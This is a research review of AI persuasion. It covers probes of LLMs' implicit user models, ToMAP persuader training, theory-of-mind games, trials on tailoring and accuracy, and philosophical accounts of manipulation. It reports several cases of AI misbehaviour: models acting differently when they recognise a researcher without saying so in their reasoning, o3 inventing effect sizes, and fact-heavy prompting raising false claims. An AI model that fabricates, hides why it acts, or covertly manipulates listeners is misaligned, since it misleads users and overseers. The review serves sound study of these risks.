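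These edits flipped 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the trait in question, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's apparent income made the model's travel suggestions cheaper. But most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about the user, and the study did not test whether the edits would change a persuader's arguments.

Holmov and colleagues also averaged these user representations and treat the result as the model's default user. The probes classified this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, calm and well-meaning, but were confident only about well-meaning. A student who has said little about themselves might get arguments that suit this default user.

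Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for using a probe. *User awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 study by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 could behave differently when they recognised the user as a particular AI researcher, but their reasoning rarely mentioned it.

### Training a persuader to use a listener model

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, combine a language model with an explicit record of the listener. The name stands for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader, theory of mind being the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or knows. The persuader is a small model with 3 billion parameters, and another language model plays the listener. Each round of training goes as follows:

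1. The persuader lists three counterclaims that someone might make against the persuasion goal.
2. An attitude predictor reads the conversation and estimates how far the listener agrees with each counterclaim, on a five-level scale. It consists of a text encoder, which turns the words into numbers, and a small neural network.
3. The persuader receives the counterclaims and the estimates in its prompt and writes its next argument.
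4. The listener replies, then rates its agreement with the goal and with the opposite of the goal, each from 0 to 4.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the persuader to make arguments that earn a high reward more likely.

The reward depends on the change in an agreement score, which combines the two ratings:

S = 0.5 + (rating of the goal − rating of its opposite) / 8

If a simulated student rates joining the stop-smoking programme at 1 and not joining at 3, the score is 0.5 − 2/8 = 0.25. If the next argument brings both ratings to 2, the score rises to 0.5. The reward for an increase is the share of the remaining distance to 1 that the listener has covered, here 0.25/0.75, or one third. Moving a listener from 0.75 to 1 would earn the full reward of 1, because Han and colleagues assume that people who mostly agree are harder to move further.

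ToMAP's reward covers only the argument and the reply that follows it. Asking "What worries you about quitting?" would usually earn no reward, even if the answer made the next argument much better. ToMAP therefore learns to guess the listener's objections, but the reward does little to teach it to ask about them.

Han and colleagues built one version of ToMAP on Qwen2.5 and another on Llama 3.2. The Qwen version raised listeners' agreement by an average of 17.5 points out of 100, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o, a much larger model. The table breaks this average down by listener and compares ToMAP with the same model before training and after reinforcement learning without the two predictors.

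| Simulated listener | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5, used in training** | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| **Llama 3.1** | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| **Phi-4** | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |

The predictors helped most with the listener used in training. When the listener was Llama 3.1, they made the persuader slightly worse, and when it was Phi-4, all the training combined added half a point. The predictors helped the version of the persuader built on Llama 3.2 with all three listeners, but they added 4.8 points with the training listener and less than 2 with each of the others.

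Giving an untrained Qwen2.5 the counterclaims and attitudes made no difference, so it had to learn to use them. A persuader trained with only the counterclaims averaged 11.9 points with the training listener, less than the 14.7 from reinforcement learning alone. A list of possible objections seems to help only if the persuader also knows which ones the listener holds. A persuader given the listener's real attitudes scored 19.4, only slightly more than the one that used the predictor.

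All of these listeners were language models. Han and colleagues had people read 100 of the conversations and judge the listener's final attitude, and their judgments matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. The listener's rating was therefore usually consistent with what it wrote, but a person might have responded differently to the same arguments. For this reason, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* evaluates simulated listeners by how closely their belief changes match those of real people.

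Later work depends on simulation even more. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) bases the reward for each step of a conversation on changes in the simulated listener's beliefs. It measures these changes from the simulated listener's internal probabilities, which a human listener could not provide.

### Does the persuader ask?

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes MindGames, a game that is very hard to win without understanding what the listener knows and values. A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, each of which can affect three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener knows only five. The listener is a simple program that picks the proposal that best fits its values,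 given the facts it has. It answers questions honestly but never volunteers information.

In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The target likes safety and fast development. It will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if it also learns that B speeds up development and increases public trust, it will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the facts about A and C and withhold the two about B.

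Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both useful facts have come up, given that neither harmful one has. Their product is highest at six facts, where it is 7.5%.

The persuader sees what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but has to find out in the hidden condition. People won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games, but its win rate in hidden games was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not clearly better than chance. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while the language models did so in at most 23%. In its first message, o1-preview typically gave away 2.3 facts,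 compared with 0.5 for people.

The models could do better with more guidance. When o1-preview had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, it won 80% of hidden games in a test of only 20. Weaker models asked many more questions in this version but did not win more often, so asking was not enough on its own. The protocol in an argument-graph system could impose the same choice between asking and revealing.

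### Persuading people without asking

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with human targets. They assigned values to the first human targets and let later ones use their own. The table shows the hidden condition.

| Target | Persuader | Games won | Questions about the target's knowledge or values, per game | Facts revealed per game |
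|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program** | People | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| | o3 | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| **People with assigned values** | People | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| | o3 | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| **People with their own values** | People | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| | o3 | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |

In one game against the program, for example, o3 sent three messages arguing that its proposal would speed up AI development and increase public trust before learning that the target disliked both. It then invented sizes for the effects, claiming a "10-point swing" in safety, although the game specified only whether each effect was an increase or a decrease.

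With people, o3 used much the same approach, asked almost no questions and won about half its games. Its leads over human persuaders in the hidden condition were small enough to be due to chance, but it clearly beat the 7.5% success rate expected from disclosing information at random. Moore and colleagues calculated that, in the hidden games with assigned values, the same messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

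When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, while a human target might switch to the one the persuader wanted. People also told the persuader things without being asked. But they were not simply gullible, since with assigned values they almost never made a choice that was worse for them than the program's would have been. People acting on their own values could also change their minds about what mattered, which the program could not do.

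Success at persuasion therefore does not prove that a system has an accurate model of its listener. A system can also succeed because it uses familiar arguments, presents many facts or has a cooperative listener. Moore and colleagues note that poor planning or an unusually unhelpful partner could also explain o3's failure against the program, so that failure does not show that o3 had no model of the target.

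When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it won 65% of games against the program, 66% against people with assigned values and 94% against people with their own values. The last figure comes from only 18 games, because the researchers dropped most of the others when the target's first choice didn't match the one predicted from their survey answers. Across both kinds of persuader, these predictions were wrong in 61% of completed games, compared with 67% expected from choosing among the three proposals at random. Confusion about the game probably explains some of the errors, since people with assigned values also made an unexpected first choice half the time. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a short questionnaire about values.

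Newer models may do better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had six models and 40 people create beliefs in fictional characters by moving the characters and objects between rooms. For instance, a player can make Anna wrongly believe that a clock is in the kitchen by letting her see it there, sending her out and then moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform people, though its results varied more with the setting. The task is closer to the revealed condition, because the player controls what each character sees and never has to ask what they believe. The result shows that GPT-5 can plan around beliefs when it has the information to work them out, but not that it would find out a real listener's beliefs before arguing.

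### Explicit and implicit user models

A user model is explicit if it is recorded outside the language model's activations and implicit if it exists only in them. The belief scores in the fees system, ToMAP's predicted attitudes and a written sentence about the student are all explicit user models.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | Anyone with access can read the entries | Requires access to the activations and a trained probe |
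| **Correction** | Change the entry | Edit the activations, which can alter other traits too |
| **Coverage** | What the designers chose to record | Potentially anything the listener's words suggest |
| **Data needs** | Surveys, labelled conversations or a trained predictor | No separate listener data, but probes need training conversations |

A designer may be able to read a system's record of a listener without knowing whether the system uses it. The untrained version of Qwen2.5 persuaded no better with the listener's attitudes in its prompt than without them. A designer can test whether the system uses the record by changing one entry, such as the worry about weight, and checking whether the arguments change.

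Correcting an implicit model is less precise. When Holmov and colleagues edited one trait in Llama-3.1-8B, they also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits. A company that uses a model through another firm's service usually cannot make such edits, because they require running the model on one's own computers.

An implicit model's wider coverage helps when a listener has a worry that no designer foresaw, but that coverage is hard to measure. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of probes on messages in which users stated their traits or gave stereotyped clues. The probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages, but about 0.4 on the traits that models inferred from ordinary conversations. Tests in which listeners state their traits can therefore give a misleading picture of what a model infers from ordinary conversation.

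The fees system needed large surveys for a single topic. A language model can discuss any topic straight away, which is probably why developers will often accept an implicit model of the listener. A practical compromise is to have the language model list the listener's likely beliefs and let the listener correct the list. The implicit model would remain, however, so deleting "short of money" from the student's record would not stop the language model from inferring it again from how the student writes.

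## Whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive

A system can keep a detailed record of its listener's beliefs, concerns and moods and still persuade no better than one that gives everyone the same argument. To test whether tailoring helps, an experimenter has to compare a persuader that has information about the listener with an otherwise identical one that lacks it. Many of the best-known results come from other comparisons, such as one between a machine that has a profile of the listener and a human who doesn't.

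### Houses and cigarettes

Two trials from around 2000 had different results. In one, Giuseppe Carenini and Johanna Moore used a program they had built to recommend houses. Each person first indicated how much they cared about features such as location and size, and the program then argued for a new house by stressing the features that mattered most to them. These arguments worked better than untailored ones.

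The other system, STOP, used smokers' answers to a four-page questionnaire to write each of them a short personal letter urging them to quit. *Lessons from a failure* describes the clinical trial, which had 2,553 participants. People who received an untailored letter were as likely to stop smoking as people who received a tailored one. The untailored letter still led more people to quit than no letter did.

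Differences between the two tasks may explain the results. How good a house is depends largely on what the buyer wants, so a program can use the buyer's priorities to choose relevant reasons. A smoker's questionnaire answers are a less direct guide to what would make them quit. It may also be harder to change someone's habit, as the letters were meant to do, than to change their opinion of a house.

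### GPT-4 with and without a profile

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly chosen side against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

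GPT-4 with this profile had 81.2% higher odds of producing greater agreement than a human opponent without one (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

This comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information it has. Comparing GPT-4 with a profile to GPT-4 without one tests tailoring alone. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a p-value of 0.04 for this difference because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) revises the p-value to 0.07. The profile raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with a profile would do better than GPT-4 without one about 60% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 69%.

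The correction removes the claim that tailoring clearly helped, but it hardly changes the strength of the evidence, which was already weak at 0.04. The best estimate is still a sizeable benefit, but the experiment was too small to estimate it precisely.

Other details of the experiment make it harder to attribute GPT-4's persuasiveness to the profile. Human opponents who saw the same profile did no better than those who didn't, though they had only a few minutes to read it and write their arguments. GPT-4's messages were also much the same with and without the profile on measures such as analytical style, emotional tone and use of pronouns. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for tailoring. It could still have picked different arguments for different people, which these measures would not detect.

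The change in opinion behind the 81.2% figure is also smaller than the figure suggests. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the experiment with 820 participants, found that people who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 of a point away from their opponent's side. Arguing for a position perhaps made them believe it more. People who debated GPT-4 when it had a profile of them moved an average of 0.14 of a point towards its side, which equals 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. More than half of the gap between the two groups came from people moving away from their human opponent's side.

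### The large British trials

Hackenburg and colleagues made the direct comparison on a far larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured each effect as the average shift, in percentage points, on a 0 to 100 agreement scale compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

They gave the models information about the participant in the prompt, in fine-tuning and through a reward model, as described in the previous section. Together these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without personal information. Tailoring therefore increased the effect by only about a twentieth, less than most other changes to the persuader did.

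| Change | Added effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Information about the participant** | 0.43 |
| **Ten times as much computing power in training** | 1.59 |
| **Instruction to supply facts and evidence** | 2.29 |
| **Reward model added to two Llama models** | 2.32 |
| **Conversation instead of a 200-word message** | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| **March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version** | 3.50 |

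Hackenburg and colleagues compared the instruction about facts with a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. They tested other strategies against the same prompt, and two of the strategies that did worse than it are ways of fitting an argument to a listener. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's experiences with sympathetic questions. Skilled people may use these methods better than the models did in 2025.

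These results are compatible with those of the GPT-4 debates. In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues equated their 81.2% increase in odds with 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale. At that rate, the 48.7% increase from the profile corresponds to roughly 6 points out of 100, with an interval from just below 0 to about 12. The British estimate of 0.43 lies inside this interval. The debate experiment was too small to distinguish a large benefit from the near-zero one found in the larger British experiment.

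### Why the gain can be small

Tailoring can help only if the same argument affects people differently. As a made-up example, suppose half of a group of smokers fear gaining weight and the other half fear losing weight. An argument about healthy eating moves the first half 12 points and the second half 8, while an argument about yoga moves the first half 8 points and the second half 12.

For example, a system might move listeners 10 points on average if it gives everyone the same argument, and 12 if it always guesses correctly what each listener fears. If it always guesses wrong, the average might be 8, which is worse than using no profile. If 60% of its guesses are right, the average is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4, a gain of only 0.4 points over giving everyone the same argument.

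A small gain from tailoring can therefore mean either that people respond to arguments in much the same way, or that their responses differ but the profile predicts them poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories in which responses differ little, but their trials don't rule out poor predictions. Earlier sections gave two reasons to expect poor predictions. Demographics did not predict which arguments against eating meat appealed to people, and language models simulated opinions badly when they had to infer a person's starting view from a profile.

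### A message written for somebody else

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested the effect of tailoring messages to the wrong kind of reader. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short social media posts from cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite profile. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal designed for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

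The table shows how persuasive people found the posts in the second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Post | Written by GPT-4.5 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic** | 4.94 | 4.40 |
| **Matched to the reader** | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| **Matched to the opposite profile** | 4.55 | 4.44 |

AI-written posts that were correctly matched to the reader scored no higher than generic ones, and wrongly matched posts scored 0.39 of a point lower. The first experiment had the same pattern. The differences for human-written posts were small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps GPT-4.5 relied more on the profile than the human writers did, which made mismatches more obvious, but the experiments did not measure this.

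The effect on donations is less clear. In the second experiment, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. The advantage of matched over generic posts was statistically significant when Caffier and colleagues combined the two kinds of writer, but not for either kind alone. In the first experiment, matched posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. Mismatched posts did not raise significantly less money than generic ones for either kind of writer in either experiment. There is thus good evidence that a wrong profile lowers people's ratings of AI-written posts, but not that it lowers their donations.

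A real system would seldom get everything about a person wrong, so this design probably exaggerates the harm of a mismatch. Participants also saw all six posts on one page, where an appeal clearly meant for someone else would stand out. Caffier and colleagues still advise fundraisers to use generic messages when they doubt their data. That seems right, given how little a correct match gained.

### Matching messages to personality

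Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 400 people advertisements tailored to the personality traits of openness or neuroticism. People with the matching trait chose the AI-written advertisements 51.1% of the time and those by human experts 48.9% of the time. This shows that a language model can tailor advertisements about as well as human experts can. But the study did not compare tailored advertisements with generic ones, so it does not show whether tailoring makes advertisements more persuasive.

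Meguellati and colleagues cite four studies by Sandra Matz and others in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. They also cite work by Lisa Argyle and others in which personal tailoring added only a little to the effect of a good generic message. Salvi and colleagues report that, in a study by Almog Simchon and others, political advertisements matched to personality were slightly more persuasive than generic ones.

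Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Asking people how persuasive a message seems is easier than measuring whether they change their minds, but the two measures can give different results, as they did in the study by Wei and colleagues after participants learned about the hidden sensors. A person may enjoy a message that suits their personality without being any more likely to act on it.

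*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and found almost no average difference between language models and human persuaders (standardised effect 0.02, p = 0.53). Only one comparison involved a tailored persuader, GPT-4 with a profile against human opponents, so the average doesn't measure the effect of tailoring. Several of the studies also used GPT-3, which makes the average out of date as a comparison between people and machines.

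### Information as the rival explanation

If profiles add so little, something else must make language models so persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. When told to supply facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

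The conditions compared to get these figures also differed in other ways, so the figures can't establish that the claims caused the persuasion. A later comparison with expert humans came closer to establishing this. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted listeners' agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more.

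The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight more hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then made another version of the AI write messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

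The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7. This fits the view that the AI's lead came mainly from how much information it supplied. However, the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together. They also left the AI less room to answer what each listener had said, so some of the loss could be because the AI adapted less to each listener.

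Human persuaders who tried harder to tailor their arguments to the listener did not do better either. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied less on facts may have differed in skill from the rest. Their reports also may not match what they did.

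The researchers offer several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A third possible reason, which bears directly on tailoring, is that a longer list is more likely to include a claim that suits the listener.

If that is right, making many arguments can partly replace a user model. An adviser who can make only one point to the silent student has to guess whether the student fears gaining or losing weight. A chatbot with room for 37 claims can mention both the eating course and the yoga classes, so knowing the student's fear in advance helps little. Tailoring should then matter most when a message is short and can be delivered only once. The evidence for this prediction is weak, because the charity posts were short and matching them increased donations in only one of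 two experiments.

### Listeners who know the issue

If the information account is right, facts should also be less persuasive to people who already know them. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue before the conversation (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Of the 14 listener characteristics that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, including age and politics, only prior knowledge and initial opinion clearly affected the lead.

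This result concerns the gap between AI and human persuaders, which could narrow because well-informed listeners respond less to the AI or because they respond more to people. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues provide some evidence, since people were less likely to change their minds, in either direction, on topics the public knew more about. An increase of one point in average knowledge, on a five-point scale, was associated with 72.9% lower odds of a change. But the knowledge ratings came from a separate group of people and described topics, not the individual participants, and familiar topics may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

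This makes a listener's prior knowledge more promising to include in a user model than their age or political party. A system that tracked which facts the listener had already heard could present new ones. None of these trials tested that kind of tailoring.

### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

Supplying more information would be a welcome way to persuade people if the information were true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

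- With the instruction to supply facts, the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.
- The newer GPT-4o persuaded people more than the older version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.
- The reward model that made the Llama models more persuasive lowered their share by 2.2 points.

Fine-tuning the same Llama models on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not clearly make the models more persuasive.

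The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. False claims also did not add to persuasiveness once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A more likely explanation is that a model made to produce many factual claims runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

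Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. In the comparison with expert humans, their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Rewarding a system for what listeners believe or how they rate a conversation will therefore do little to discourage errors.

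The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is largest when a persuader combines the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that such a persuader would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

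A designer could avoid much of this by restricting the system to checked arguments, as in the fees system. This would limit how many facts the system could supply, though a large library of checked arguments might still contain more than enough for any one conversation.

### Replying to the listener's own reasons

The small chatbot studies reported larger effects when people stated their concerns than the university-fees trial did when it predicted them. Profiles may fail because they describe groups, and answering a person's own reasons might work better.

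The best-known case for this view is a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand on belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Caffier and colleagues report that these conversations reduced confidence in the theory by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and that the effect lasted two months. A general leaflet could hardly address the photograph or document that convinced a given believer.

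But the control group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject. The experiment therefore shows that the whole conversation worked, but not how much of the effect came from replying to the person's reasons and how much from presenting many facts about the theory. A well-informed lecture on the theory might have worked as well.

The British trials came closer to testing this directly. The personal information that the researchers put in the prompt included the participant's own explanation of their opinion, yet it added less than 1 point. This is evidence against the view, but weaker than it seems, because the models in the comparison condition could also adapt. They had not seen the explanation, but they could read everything the participant wrote during the conversation, so the test mainly measured the benefit of knowing a person's reasons a few minutes earlier.

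Conversation was about 3 points more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, which could not respond to the listener. That difference is seven or eight times the gain from personal information. But a conversation also lasts longer, holds people's attention and has room for more claims, so adaptation might account for most of the difference or very little of it.

The trials look less contradictory with these baselines in mind. A profile added nothing to the STOP letters and little or nothing to the charity posts, compared with sending everyone the same message. It also added little in conversations, compared with a model that could already respond to the listener. Both results weigh against profiles of this kind. Neither shows how much answering the listener's actual objection adds to persuasion, because no large trial has compared a model that can do this with an otherwise identical one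 that can't.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of tailoring by pairing listeners who hold the same opinion for different reasons. The AI would write its replies for the first listener, and the second would receive the same replies in the same order. Both would get the same facts at the same speed, but only the first would get answers to their own points. The AI would have to avoid referring directly to what the first listener had said, because some replies would otherwise make no sense to the second. If both listeners changed their opinions by the same amount, the value of conversation would come from the information and attention it brings.

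### Long acquaintance and rich records

All of these tests used profiles with little information about the listener. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six facts about a person, and Caffier and colleagues used four. The fullest profile in the British trials had 11 entries. None of the persuaders had access to a listener's medical history, purchases, private messages or months of earlier conversations.

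Salvi and colleagues expect that detailed behavioural data would make tailoring stronger. In the example of the two groups of smokers, better data could raise the gain from 0.4 points to at most 2, because even a persuader that guessed perfectly would still be choosing between the same two arguments. Detailed data could allow a larger gain by supplying arguments that no generic message contains. A system might remind a smoker that they were out of breath on the stairs last week, or that they promised their daughter they would stop. The trials didn't test such arguments, because the persuaders did not have the information to make them.

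These studies also provide little evidence about trust. In the comparison with experts, persuader and listener were strangers who typed to each other for about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that the AI's lead may not hold against a friend or a family doctor. It is also uncertain how persuasive an AI would be to someone who has used it daily for months.

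The effect of a single conversation also fades. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader that talks to someone every week could renew the effect before it fades and learn which arguments had lasted, but the listener could also tire of it. These experiments did not study such ongoing contact, so their small estimates for tailoring apply to a persuader that has a short profile of a stranger and one conversation in which to use it.

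## When tailored persuasion becomes manipulation

Suppose an adviser who wants a student to join a stop-smoking programme learns that the student is afraid of gaining weight. The adviser can address that fear or exploit it. Both approaches are tailored, and either might persuade the student to join. Most people would call only the second manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two.

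### Three accounts

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are a person's beliefs, desires and emotions, and manipulating someone means trying to move one of them away from its ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their decision. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their relevance.

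Noggle judges influence by the setting the influencer considers ideal for the other person. Someone who honestly passes on a mistaken belief is therefore neither lying nor manipulating. Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, although what they do may be worse. The account also allows some influence that works without argument, such as describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

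In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat secrecy as the central feature of manipulation. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They see the deeper harm as the loss of autonomy, so a covert influence can be manipulative even if the person ends up better off.

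These accounts differ on whether open temptation is manipulation. One of Noggle's examples is Satan openly tempting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) raises a similar problem with guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which people usually notice but still call manipulative. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader "Mistake Account" to cover such pressure. It treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include giving in against one's better judgement.

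Software adds a further difficulty, because it may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer four questions instead of a single definition:

- **Incentive:** Does changing the person increase the reward that the system receives in training?
- **Intent:** Does the system behave as if it were planning its effect on the person, or did the effect come about by chance?
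- **Covertness:** How far is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them?
- **Harm:** Is the person worse off than they would have been without the influence?

All four are hard to measure. Asking people whether they noticed an influence can prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires guessing what the person would otherwise have come to think, and people's views change anyway. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, since someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) more cautiously treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy.

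Michael Klenk avoids the problem of intention in another way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. That fairly describes a strategy that only maximises predicted acceptance.

### Four cases

Here are four things a stop-smoking system might do:

1. **Match a concern.** The student says that they fear gaining weight, and the system mentions the healthy eating course, which would help.
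2. **Use a false belief.** The student thinks that nearly everyone who joins the programme quits. The system has records showing that most people don't, and says, "If you want to be finished with cigarettes by your exams, sign up today."
3. **Wait for distress.** The system holds back a warning about lung cancer until the student is upset about a failed exam.
4. **Omit a weak premise.** The system says, "Smoking will kill you, so join our programme." It leaves out the premise that the programme helps people quit because it predicts that the student would doubt it.

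The table applies the accounts to these cases. For Noggle's, it assumes that a person chose the tactic and knew what it would do.

| | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Match a concern** | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless the matching is hidden and exploits a weakness | Little sign of covertness or harm |
| **Use a false belief** | Manipulation | Manipulation | Covert, and harmful if the student would have chosen better with the facts |
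| **Wait for distress** | Manipulation, because the exam has no bearing on the risk | Manipulation, if the student can't tell why the warning came then | Covert, but quitting may leave the student better off |
| **Omit a weak premise** | Manipulation | Probably manipulation, if the student does not notice the gap | Covert, and harmful if the programme doesn't work |

The first case is easy because the student named the concern. It would be harder if the system had inferred it, as the fees system did from a personality test. On Noggle's account, it doesn't matter how the persuader found out, provided the reason is relevant. On the hidden-influence account, the answer depends on whether the concern is also a weakness. A wish to save money isn't a weakness, but a fear of gaining weight might be for a student with an eating disorder, and the user model could record both in the same way.

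In the second case, the system says nothing false. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real crashes. Alan Turing avoided this problem by admitting that he doubted his religious premises. If the system truthfully said, "Most people who join don't quit, but your chances are better than on your own," the objection would no longer hold on any of the three accounts.

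The accounts differ most over distress. Noggle describes a man who reminds his partner of possible layoffs at her work so that she will be too anxious to resist him about where to spend the holidays. Distress over the failed exam weakens the student's resistance in the same way. If the student were instead upset because a grandfather had just died of lung cancer, fear of smoking would fit the facts, and a persuader who sincerely thought so would be counselling, in Noggle's terms. Susser and colleagues would still have grounds to object if the system had secretly chosen the moment because grief lowers resistance. The justification test for emotional appeals would also miss this use of timing, because it checks only whether the fear suits the evidence.

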